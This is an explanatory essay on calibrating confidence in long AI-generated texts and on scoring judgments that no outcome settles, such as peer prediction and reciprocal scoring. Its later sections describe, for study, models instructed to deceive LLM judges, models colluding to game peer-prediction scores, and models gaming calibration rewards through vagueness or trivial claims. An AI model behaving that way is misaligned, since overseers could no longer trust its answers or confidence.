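A forecast question has one answer, so one probability is enough, but a report on the safety of a bridge may make dozens of claims. If its author adds "I'm 80% confident in this report", the 80% could be the chance that every claim is true, the share of claims that are true, or the chance that the conclusion is right. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out the same ambiguity between an 80% chance that an answer is completely correct and certainty that it is 80% correct.

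Suppose a report makes ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. The table compares the case where the claims are independent with the case where they all come from one source, which is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

| | Independent claims | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of true claims | 9 | 9 |
| Chance that all ten are true | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that at least eight are true | 93% | 90% |
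| Chance that five or fewer are true | 0.2% | 10% |

A 90% probability for each claim is calibrated in both cases, but the report with one source is far more likely to be entirely correct and about 60 times as likely to be wrong on at least half of its claims. The chance that the conclusion is right also depends on how many of the claims must be true to support it. If the claims are independent, that chance is 35% when all ten must be true and 90% when only one particular claim must be.

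### Scoring each claim

The most direct solution is to split a text into single claims and give each a probability. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested this on seven open models, which wrote biographies and answered questions on other topics. GPT-4o divided each text into claims that made sense on their own, then checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, of five confidence measures for Llama 3 8B. LongFact covers 38 topics, and WildHallu covers people and things that users asked chatbots about.

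| Confidence in a claim | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's other answers that support it | 10.0 | 8.5 | 11.1 |
| The same, ignoring answers that don't mention it | 37.4 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| The model's own rating from 0 to 10 | 26.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Token probability of "True", claim shown alone | 32.6 | 14.3 | 19.2 |
| Token probability of "True", claim shown in context | 35.5 | 11.9 | 12.5 |

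The measures in the first two rows can give very different scores when other answers omit a claim. Suppose a biography includes an invented prize, which one of ten other answers repeats and the other nine don't mention. The first measure gives the claim 10%, and the second gives it 100% because no answer contradicts it.

Calibration was usually worse for single claims than for whole texts. To score a whole text, the study compared the average confidence in its claims with the share that were true. For the three smallest models, the calibration error was larger for single claims in 41 of 45 comparisons. One reason is that overconfidence in some claims and underconfidence in others can cancel out within a text.

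The study also reports much worse Brier scores for single claims, but some of the difference would appear even if the estimates were perfectly calibrated. For ten independent claims at a calibrated 90%, the expected Brier score is 0.09 per claim. The expected squared error for the share of claims that are true is only 0.009, because averaging removes most of the random variation.

To avoid repeated sampling, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model gives each sentence a score *f* between 0 and 1, and the reward for a confidence *c* rises with

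*f* ln *c* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *c*).

This is the logarithmic score with a graded outcome. After training on WildHallu, Llama 3 8B rated the sentences of biographies with a calibration error of 4 points, compared with 26 for a version that had learned only from examples and 29.5 for an earlier sampling method. When the model wrote and rated its own biographies, the error was 11 points. In one test, the trained model was about 20 times as fast as the sampling method.

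The original ambiguity remains within individual sentences. The reward is highest when *c* equals the average *f*, so the best *c* is the same for a sentence that is certainly two-thirds right and for one that has a two-thirds chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong.

### What claim-level scores miss

The way a text is split into claims affects its score. "Byrne designed cars for Benetton and Ferrari" could count as one claim or two, and an error about Ferrari lowers the score more if it counts as one. Splitting can also hide errors. If a biography mixes the careers of two people with the same name, each claim may be true of one of them, even though the whole biography is true of neither. *Atomic Calibration* cites a measure that Chiang and Lee designed for texts with ambiguous names.

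Errors in checking distort the calibration curve. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 20% of false ones. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the checker will accept about 91% of the claims the model rates at 95%, and 35% of those it rates at 20%. The probabilities will look too extreme in both directions even though they are calibrated. If the checker is itself a language model, it may make some of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer, although giving it outside evidence should help.

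Trivial claims can improve a text's scores without making it more useful. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of ten important claims, and six are true. Its calibration error is 30 points. If it adds twenty trivial claims at 99%, all of them true, the error falls to 11 points and the share of true claims rises from 60% to 87%. Models already write some claims like these. *Atomic Calibration* found that confidence based on sampling was lowest in the middle of a text. This is probably because openings and endings contain general statements, such as that a person is famous, which most of the model's answers repeat.

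Omissions are harder to fix. A drug leaflet could give calibrated probabilities for five mild side effects and leave out a fatal one. No score for the claims in the leaflet will detect this. Weighting claims by importance would reduce the reward for trivial ones, but no one can penalize an omission without knowing what is missing.

### Correctness as a matter of degree

A judge who grades the whole answer can account for omissions and relevance. Huang and colleagues grade each answer from 0 to 5 and get a probability for each grade from the model, either by having it grade its own answer many times or by measuring how similar the answer is to others it has written.

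Suppose a model grades its answer ten times and gives two 3s, five 4s and three 5s. Its probabilities for those grades are 20%, 50% and 30%, which give an expected grade of 4.1 and an 80% chance of at least a 4. A single overall confidence of 80% would leave unclear whether it described the expected grade or the chance of at least a 4.

To measure calibration, Huang and colleagues calculate the error separately for each grade, then average the errors according to how often each grade occurs. They also measure how well the expected grades correlate with the real ones. Both measures are needed because a method can do well on the first and badly on the second. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, one method always put nearly all its confidence on the lowest grade. Its predictions had almost no correlation with quality (0.007), but its calibration error was 28 points, lower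 than that of four of the five other methods. The error can be this low because predicting 0% for a grade that occurs 20% of the time is only 20 points wrong, and the large error at the lowest grade counts for little if few answers receive that grade.

The best method on ASQA, which compared several answers in a way adapted to the task, had an error of 18 points and a correlation of 0.47. On ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations, the highest correlation was only 0.27. Agreement between two lists of facts is easier to judge than agreement between two explanations.

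GPT-4 supplied most of the real grades. On ASQA, its grades correlated with human judgments at 0.76, compared with 0.48 for an automatic score designed for the task. However, Huang and colleagues note that such graders tend to favor longer answers. A grade also doesn't show which sentences to doubt. It is more useful for deciding what to do with the whole text. For example, Huang and colleagues use it to send a question to a more expensive model when a cheap one has low confidence in its answer.

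### Judging a text by its readers' predictions

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third approach, measuring what readers can predict from a text. Mielke and colleagues had used the term "linguistic calibration" in 2022 for single statements whose wording matches their chance of being right. Band and colleagues extended it to long texts, and later work on hedging in long answers often builds on their paper.

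Under one definition, a model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if the probabilities the reader forms from its text are calibrated. The reader reads the text, later meets a related question, and gives each possible answer a probability based on what they read. For example, when doctors who have read a model's notes give the most likely diagnosis a 70% probability, that diagnosis should be correct about 70% of the time. This approach needs no list of claims, because the readers' questions determine which parts of the text matter.

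It also turns the calibration of a text into the calibration of ordinary probabilities, so developers can use a proper scoring rule as a reward. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in four steps.

1. Claude 2 turns trivia questions into open requests. A question about the book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel becomes a request for a paragraph about that book.
2. Llama writes eight paragraphs for each request, and Claude merges them into one that expresses confidence according to how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight name *Treasure Island*, the merged paragraph might give it 75%. Llama then trains on 10,000 merged paragraphs.
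3. Claude plays the reader. It sees a paragraph and the original question, lists the answers the paragraph suggests, and gives each a probability without using its own knowledge. Two smaller models learn to imitate it, one by listing answers and the other by giving probabilities.
4. In reinforcement learning, Llama writes new paragraphs and the smaller models read them. The reward is the logarithm of the probability they give to the right answer.

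The simulated reader judges each answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 100%. Llama could exploit this by making three rival answers all sound certain. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, which is the gap between the total and 100% multiplied by a constant. They prove that the reward is strictly proper if the constant is above 1, and they use 5.

### Results on trivia, science and biographies

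The table compares the trained model with a version of Llama trained with reinforcement learning only to include right answers. The error is the reader's calibration error in percentage points. For biographies, both measures apply to individual claims.

| Test | Accuracy, trained for right answers | Accuracy, all four steps | Error, trained for right answers | Error, steps 1 and 2 only | Error, all four steps |
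|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same source as training) | 63% | 65% | 37 | 17 | 11 |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 64% | 66% | 36 | 16 | 9 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56% | 57% | 44 | 31 | 21 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 38% | 39% | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Biographies | 40% | 47% | 60 | 30 | 27 |

The comparison with the model trained for right answers exaggerates the benefit of reinforcement learning. That model doesn't express confidence, so Band and colleagues treat everything it writes as 100% certain, and its calibration error is the share it gets wrong. Learning from the merged paragraphs removes much of this error, and reinforcement learning then reduces what remains by 3 to 10 points.

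Calibration carried over only partly to new subjects, as it did for models trained on short answers. The error was about twice as large on science questions as on TriviaQA, and about three times as large on biomedical questions. The biographies are a harder test in one respect, because training rewarded each paragraph only for how well it answered a single question. The lower error on the biographies shows that the model also learned to express doubt about other claims.

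Some of the higher accuracy on biographies came from vagueness. Band and colleagues found that their models made more claims that were true but imprecise. In a paragraph about Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula 1 cars, the model gave a 75% probability that he had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and described as certain only that he had had "a profound impact" on the sport.

Readers' questions can reveal omissions that claim-level scores miss. If a paragraph suggests no answer to a question, Band and colleagues score the paragraph as if it gave a wrong answer with 100% confidence. But this method catches only omissions that someone thinks to ask about, and Band and colleagues took all their questions from existing quizzes.

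The results also depend on Claude's reading of the text. When people read the TriviaQA paragraphs instead, the calibration error was 12 points, close to the 11 points with the simulated reader. But Band and colleagues removed five of their 15 readers because their answers had stopped agreeing with Claude's, so the remaining group was partly selected for reading as Claude does. Even then, the confidence that people took from a paragraph correlated with Claude's at only 0.63, compared with 0.89 between two people. Many of the paragraphs used percentages, which leave little room for interpretation, and readers are likely to differ more when confidence is expressed in words.

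### What hedging words mean to readers

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". Band and colleagues used Claude to turn hedges into numbers they could score. They gave it a short list from a 1990 study by Thomas Wallsten, in which "possible" means 30%, "likely" 75% and "almost certain" 95%, and let it estimate values for other phrases. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a longer list of 115 phrases from earlier studies, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. If an answer contains several hedges, they average the values, because people seem to do the same.

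An average can hide wide disagreement. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. But according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a review of 20 studies covering 52 expressions found broad agreement on most of them, with "possible" the notable exception.

The subject also changes how people read a hedge. They take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common. Severe consequences have the same effect, so "a slight chance" of a stroke may sound more likely than "a slight chance" of a headache. A model that uses each phrase consistently can therefore still give readers miscalibrated beliefs.

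Language models make poor substitutes for human readers when their own estimate of a claim affects how they interpret its hedges. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research in which models gave probability phrases roughly the same values as people did, but shifted those values toward their own estimate of the statement's probability much more than people did. If a model already rates a false claim as likely, it may read "possibly" as stronger than a human reader would, and telling it to ignore its own knowledge may not fully prevent this.

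### Whether models' hedges match their accuracy

Duan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, now an old model, uses hedges as people understand them. They asked it to include hedges in its answers, then found the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right. The table compares some of these values, fitted to science questions, with how people interpret the same phrases.

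| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

Readers would trust "very likely" far too much and "I think" slightly too little. The exact values deserve little weight, though. The 0% for "likely" suggests that the model rarely used the word in this test, and three quite different phrases all received 35.5%.

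When GPT-4o's hedges on school arithmetic were scored using the probabilities people assign to them, they separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance, with a discrimination of 41%. The fitted values raised this to about 60%, but the hedges would still have misled a reader who didn't have those values.

Other studies compare a model's hedges with the agreement among its sampled answers instead of with its accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a measure of this match, where 1 is perfect. Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee calibration, because a model's answers also agree when it keeps repeating the same mistake. Models also tend to hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites findings that they tend to sound decisive and helpful rather than express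 doubt, and that they explain probabilities less often when a situation is severe or the user sounds anxious.

Recent methods try to choose better hedges without changing what the model claims. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures how well repeated samples agree with each claim, then adds a matching phrase from a fixed table to the sentence. The model is trained on the revised answers so that it can later hedge without repeated sampling. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a small model trained to hedge in words gave better confidence estimates than written probabilities did on one set of factual questions.

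Readers can disagree about how confident a hedged answer sounds, so Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent the answer by a spread of probabilities, with an average and a measure of how closely readers agree. They correct the average using answers known to be right or wrong, find phrases with a similar average and spread, and have a language model rewrite the answer with those phrases. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the correction.

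The method deliberately keeps the original amount of disagreement among readers, so unclear answers stay unclear. If readers put an answer anywhere between 20% and 90%, their estimates for the rewritten version should be just as spread out, but around a better average. Language models acted as the readers who supplied the values for each phrase, so the spread may not match the disagreement among people. The tests used multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so it's unclear how well the rewriting would work on a report with forty claims.

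## Judgments that no outcome will settle

Nobody can look up whether a research direction is promising, whether an argument about free will is sound, or how many people a different policy would have saved. People still want probabilities for such judgments because they have to decide what to fund, believe or do.

### What a 70% probability could mean

The policy claim is the clearest of the three. Suppose someone gives a 70% probability to the claim that an earlier mask mandate would have saved at least 10,000 lives. We can say what would make this claim true, even though nobody can observe what would have happened.

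An argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and all the premises are true. If the conclusion certainly follows from three independent premises, each with a 90% chance of being true, the argument has a 73% chance of being sound. A logician can often check whether the conclusion follows. But no test may exist for a premise such as "nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't avoid", and philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are true or false at all.

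"Promising" is the hardest case because people mean different things by it. One reviewer may mean that the research will probably produce useful papers, and another that it will probably lead to a breakthrough. If the first puts the chance that the research is promising at 70% and the second at 20%, they may still agree on how likely each outcome is.

There is a simple argument that a probability has no meaning without a truth condition, a statement of what would make the claim true. If a claim is neither true nor false, we can't include it when we check whether 70% of the claims given a 70% probability are true, and we can't apply a scoring rule to it. The equivalent bet test doesn't help either, because nobody could say when the bet should pay out. On this view, someone who gives such a claim a 70% probability is only reporting how strongly they feel.

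This objection is weak when applied to the policy claim. Julius Caesar either sneezed on his tenth birthday or didn't, and although we will never learn which, a bet on it makes sense if we imagine an all-knowing referee settling it. The same is true of the mask mandate, at least if there is a fact about what would have happened.

Probabilities for vaguer claims can guide choices. A funder who gives one project 70% and another 40% should prefer the first if the costs and benefits are the same. This shows that the numbers express an attitude, but not that they can be calibrated.

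A better reply is to replace the vague claim with a definite one, such as "in ten years, most specialists on a panel will say that this research answered an important question". This claim can be true or false, but it is about what a panel will say, so a reviewer who gave 70% to "promising" might give this claim 50%.

### The argument from a good record

Suppose a forecaster with a good record on elections and inflation gives 70% to the claim that a past tax cut raised employment. The usual argument for trusting this number has three premises:

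1. The forecaster is calibrated on questions whose answers became known.
2. The forecaster reached the estimate about the tax cut in the same way as those earlier estimates.
3. The forecaster is no more prone to error on questions that nobody can check than on questions that somebody can.

If all three are true, about 70% of the uncheckable claims to which the forecaster gives 70% should be true.

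Few people have a record long enough to show that they are calibrated. Reliably telling 80% from 70% takes about 137 unrelated judgments at a single probability level, and a person's calibration also changes with the difficulty of the questions. AI systems are easier to test because a model can answer thousands of questions in a day. But developers often replace their models, and a model's record may not apply to a new version or a different prompt.

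People may form estimates differently when no outcome will settle the question. A forecaster can start an election forecast from polls and past elections, but someone estimating the effect of a tax cut has no list of tax cuts with known effects to start from, so their political views may have more influence. People may also think harder when they expect someone to check the answer.

An AI model runs the same program for every question, but its answers may draw on evidence for one question and repeat a common opinion for another. Reinforcement learning for calibration has also relied on questions with known answers, and its benefits only partly carried over even to other questions with known answers. Alexander writes that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines as questions become less traditional.

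We can partly test this premise by mixing questions whose answers only the tester knows with questions nobody can check. For example, a historian could judge claims about a war that the tester can check against sealed archives. If the historian can't tell these claims from the uncheckable ones and is still calibrated on them, the historian's calibration doesn't depend on expecting to be checked.

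The premise that uncheckable questions are no more misleading than checkable ones is the weakest of the three. Checkable questions tend to be about measurable events in the near future, and their answers help forecasters correct their mistakes. Uncheckable questions often involve vague terms, long periods and strong loyalties. Suppose a judge, whether a person or an AI system, makes 70% claims that are true 70% of the time on checkable questions but only 55% of the time on the rest. The judge will look calibrated on every test, because tests can only include checkable questions.

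The best available evidence of a judge's calibration on questions that no outcome will settle is a trend among questions we can check. We could sort those by how long they took to settle, or by how much experts argued about the answer. If a judge's 70% claims are true 70% of the time on questions that took a month to settle, 65% on those that took a year and 60% on those that took ten years, we should probably read the judge's 70% on a question that can't be settled as 60% or less. This assumes the trend continues beyond the questions we can check.

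The same problem affects recalibration, because nobody can check whether a correction fitted to questions with answers also suits questions without them.

A good record is still a reason to prefer one judge to another when we know nothing else about them, but this is a weaker claim than saying we can take the judge's 70% at face value.

### When a judge without feedback should expect to be calibrated

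Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, is always certain of being well calibrated. He thought this counted against the theory of coherence. Real forecasters often turn out to be miscalibrated, and someone who is certain of being calibrated can't prepare for that.

Kadane and Lichtenstein examined how this result depends on feedback. If a coherent judge knows the outcomes of all earlier events when assessing each new one, the judge should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, whether the judge should expect to be calibrated depends on how the judge thinks the events are related. For events whose order makes no difference to the judge's probabilities, the judge should expect to be calibrated if and only if the judge regards them all as independent.

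Seeing outcomes can improve a judge's later estimates, as in the earlier example of a jar with either 80% or 20% red beads. A judge who sees no results can't do better than saying 50% for every draw. After eight red beads in ten draws, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that the jar is the mostly red one, so a judge who has seen those draws should say almost exactly 80% for the next one.

Many sets of uncheckable judgments depend on a shared unknown. Suppose an expert estimates the probability that each of a hundred proposals in one field is promising, and nearly all of them depend on whether a single theory is right. If the expert is unsure about the theory, giving 50% to every proposal may be reasonable. But the expert should expect that either far more or far fewer than half are promising, and without feedback will never find out which.

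*Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argues that people who are unsure whether their future probabilities will match the observed frequencies can never regard any two events as independent. Suppose an economist gives 70% to each of two unrelated claims, but thinks it equally likely that 60% or 80% of the claims she gives 70% are true. If she learns that one claim is true, the higher figure becomes more likely, so her probability for the other should rise to about 71%.

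That change is tiny, but the doubt matters over many claims. The share of her 70% claims that are true will be close to either 60% or 80%, and she has no reason to expect exactly 70%. Together, the two results mean that a judge who doubts their own calibration, as a sensible judge should, can't expect to be calibrated without feedback.

Unknown outcomes also make it hard for the person relying on the judge to interpret a stated probability. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* considers a decision maker who asks an expert about a single event, and suggests that calibration cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker. Suppose an expert says "70%" about 30% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Hearing "70%" should then triple a listener's odds, moving someone who started at 50% to 75% and someone who started at 20% to 43%. To work this out, the listener has to know how often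 the expert says "70%" about true and false claims, which nobody can count when the truth stays unknown.

### Predicting a more careful verdict

Researchers have looked for other things to score predictions against, and one option is a verdict that someone will reach later, after more work. If a panel will spend a week on 20 of 1,000 research proposals, forecasters can predict its verdict on every proposal, and a proper scoring rule can reward their predictions for those 20.

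Ought, a research organization, tried to train programs to predict the judgments people reach after careful thought. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that one such judgment could take five hours, which makes it impractical to collect the many examples that machine learning needs. Ought planned to collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then use both to predict slow judgments. It wanted the predictions to stay calibrated in unfamiliar situations, so that a system would ask a person for help when it should.

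Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). Some people judged numerical claims, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They gave a probability after 15 seconds and could revise it over the next minute, then again over three more minutes. Others judged statements by American politicians and could search the internet for up to eight minutes in total.

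The programs had to predict the probability each person gave at the end. The table shows the average squared error of several methods, some of which had access to the right answers.

| Method | Numerical claims | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Predict that everyone is certain of the right answer | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's average response to true or to false claims | 0.111 | 0.112 |
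| Best method without the right answers | 0.098 | 0.123 |

Predicting the right answer, on the assumption that people would know it too, scored much worse than predicting 50% every time. To score well, a program has to predict people's mistakes and doubts as well as the truth.

The best methods needed few slow judgments. When Evans and colleagues hid 97% of the slow judgments in the training data, the lowest errors rose only to 0.112 and 0.127. But they concluded that their data were a poor test of the plan. The quick and slow judgments were more alike than they had hoped, they couldn't distinguish most differences between people from noise, and they had too few questions for a program to learn which ones people find hard. Today's language models might do much better because they know far more about the world.

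The project also began a test closer to open-ended judgment, in which researchers rated how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work. It didn't collect enough ratings to report results.

In another experiment, forecasters predicted what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, would conclude about ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's laws had favored industry more than those of continental Europe. She then spent six hours evaluating eight of the claims, chosen at random. The forecasters didn't know which ones she would evaluate, so they had reason to predict all ten carefully. An organizer could use the same method to get predictions on a hundred claims and pay for only eight evaluations.

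Forecasters already interested in forecasting scored about −0.5 on average on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is perfect. Van Nostrand's own three-minute first guesses and the predictions of paid online workers both scored about −4. The predictions cost about 20% more than asking her directly, although forecasters could cover many more claims at once. Eight claims from one book are too few to judge calibration with much confidence.

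Anyone who can influence the verdict can manipulate the method. Van Nostrand decided after reading the evidence that forecasters had gathered, with their opinions removed. A forecaster who expected her to accept a claim could have supplied only the evidence in its favor.

Even without manipulation, a forecaster can predict a panel's verdicts well and still misjudge the truth. Suppose a panel accepts 90% of arguments by famous philosophers, although only 60% are sound. A forecaster who gives each argument a 90% chance is calibrated about the panel's verdicts but 30 points overconfident about the arguments' soundness. A proper scoring rule applied to the verdicts will reward the 90% forecast, and more training on them will strengthen the error. Giving the panel more time helps only if extra thought makes its verdicts more accurate.

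### The Bayesian truth serum

No later verdict is needed for the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. People then earn points for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted:

information score = ln(share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it).

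They lose points for predicting the shares badly. If *x*ₖ is the share who gave answer *k* and *y*ₖ is the share a person predicted, then

prediction score = Σ *x*ₖ ln(*y*ₖ / *x*ₖ).

A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores below zero. Suppose five researchers say whether a research direction is promising. Two say yes and predict that 40% will say yes. The other three say no and predict that 10% will say yes.

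| | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each researcher who says yes | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Each researcher who says no | −0.24 | −0.31 | −0.55 |

The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is about 17%, but 40% of the researchers said yes. Because "yes" was more common than predicted, it scores well even though most of the group disagreed.

The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who likes the research direction will usually give a higher estimate of how many others like it than someone who doesn't. Each person therefore expects their own opinion to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and people with the same information would have the same beliefs. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger,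 Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites later research that found that the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

Someone who can guess which answer will be surprisingly common can exploit the method. If one of the researchers who says no switches to yes but keeps the same prediction, that person's total score rises from −0.55 to 0.49. Friends could also agree to give the same unusual answer. The proof rules out such manipulation only by assuming that everyone else is honest and that nobody can predict the group's answers better than anyone else.

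An honest opinion can also be wrong. If the whole field has a false belief about what makes research succeed, the truth serum will encourage its members to report that belief. The answers in this example also aren't probabilities. An organizer could ask people to choose among "about 50%", "about 70%" and "about 90%", but the scores would still show only which level was more common than expected.

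### Peer prediction for language models

Peer prediction is a family of methods, including the truth serum, that score people's answers by comparing them with other people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted one of these methods to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, called the expert, then estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after it sees another's. The model whose answer the expert saw earns

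ln(probability after seeing the answer) − ln(probability before seeing it).

Suppose one model writes that a bridge collapsed because of metal fatigue, and another writes that repeated loads had cracked the steel. If the first answer raises the expert's probability for the second from 10% to 30%, the first model scores ln 3, or about 1.1. An invented story about an earthquake would probably score less, because it wouldn't help the expert predict an honest model's answer. The expert only has to recognize that one answer makes another more likely, so it doesn't need the correct explanation for the collapse.

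Qiu and colleagues first lowered the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The questions came from a collection of about 37,000 on 85 subjects, including law and philosophy, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters.

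They compared peer prediction with using a language model as a judge, now a common substitute for an outcome. The judge rates the quality of each answer, and training rewards high ratings. This worked less well than peer prediction, even when the judge had seven billion parameters. When the models being judged were 5 to 20 times the judge's size and had instructions to deceive, its ratings predicted which answers were honest worse than random guessing did. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the gap in size grew, and still worked when the expert was more than 100 times smaller than the other models.

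A model can easily exploit a judge by writing answers that sound right to it. Even a model that isn't trying to mislead the judge may learn to write longer answers, because model judges tend to favor them. A model that learns to predict any judge's ratings has learned how that judge rates answers, which may differ from how good the answers are.

The proofs for peer prediction cover a model that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as a problem that needs more research. If all the models put the same odd phrase in their answers, each answer will help the expert predict the others. This can also happen without planning. If most of the models learned the same misconception in training, an answer that repeats it will help the expert predict what the others will say.

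The proofs also assume that either everyone starts from the same background beliefs or the pools of models and experts are large and varied. Models trained on similar text may agree so closely that a large pool adds little variety.

The experiment shows that training can improve accuracy without using the answers, but the researchers could measure success only on questions that had answers, so it doesn't show that the method works where none exist. They also didn't train models to state probabilities, so the results concern truthfulness rather than calibration.

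### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, an organizer divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and rewards each person for giving probabilities close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, the best way to match their median is to look for the truth too.

Karger and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any shared answer wins, so they might settle on zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and believe that serious work leads everyone to the same answer, they have to do the work too.

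Forecasters can also gain by copying a bias they expect in the other team, or by ignoring evidence they think the other team will miss. Large teams reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. A simpler way to cheat is to agree on numbers with a friend on the other team, so organizers have to keep team membership secret.

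Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would have answers within a month, such as the price of oil. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group could win prizes for forecasts close to the outcomes, the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third through a random draw. The first two groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate (−0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and both were more accurate than the third group's (−0.34).

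This is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real application. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the actual outcomes, so they had a reason to be right. On a question that will never have an answer, each team can only try to predict the other team's estimate.

The experiment also provides little evidence about calibration. People gave five values for each quantity, including one with a 5% chance of being above the truth and one with a 95% chance. The researchers assessed all five by their squared distance from the outcome. That measure isn't a proper score for ranges, because a forecaster does best on it by giving the same number five times. On this measure, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes.

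The second study included questions that no outcome could settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their median estimate was that the highest-ranked combination, which included a mask mandate and a three-week stay-at-home order, would prevent more than 40,000 deaths.

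The two teams agreed, but their forecasts were too low. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 without a new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecasters had given roughly a 25% chance of a 2020 toll at least as high as the actual one, so that error alone wasn't very surprising. But the 2021 forecast erred in the same direction, and comparing the two teams could not have revealed either error.

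The estimates of the policies' effects could still be good, because an error in the total can cancel out when we subtract one forecast from another. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but not others. The forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The policies in those studies were often less strict, so the comparison can't show whether the forecasters' ranking was right.

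In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose the same approach for judgments such as how insightful an explanation is or how much a measure would reduce a risk. For these judgments, the difference between matching people's answers and being right may be larger, because two groups of experts from the same background can share a taste in explanations.

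### What a policy would have caused

The COVID-19 forecasters were told to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same. Without that instruction, they would have been making ordinary conditional forecasts, which can give the wrong answer to a causal question even when perfectly calibrated. The table shows invented figures for a mask mandate that cuts deaths by 20% in any wave of infection.

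| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this wave | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a mandate | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths without a mandate | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 80,000 | 32,000 |

Most mask mandates happen in severe waves, so the average number of deaths is 70,400 if there is a mandate and 52,000 if there isn't. A calibrated conditional forecaster would report these numbers, and a careless reader would conclude that mask mandates cause deaths, even though a mandate saves 14,000 lives on average.

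The solution is to forecast deaths separately for severe and mild waves. Alexander reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see this as a way to build causal forecasts out of conditional ones. Ten factors like wave severity, with two possible values each, would require 1,024 forecasts, which is far too many for people but would have only a modest cost with an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works. The method also fails if it leaves out a factor that influences both the policy and the result.

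Researchers can check causal forecasts directly in games that can be replayed, such as the Freeciv games in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a civilization survives in 70 of 100 replays when it becomes a democracy and in 40 of 100 when it stays a monarchy. Becoming a democracy raised its chance of survival by about 30 percentage points, and researchers can compare that figure with a forecast.

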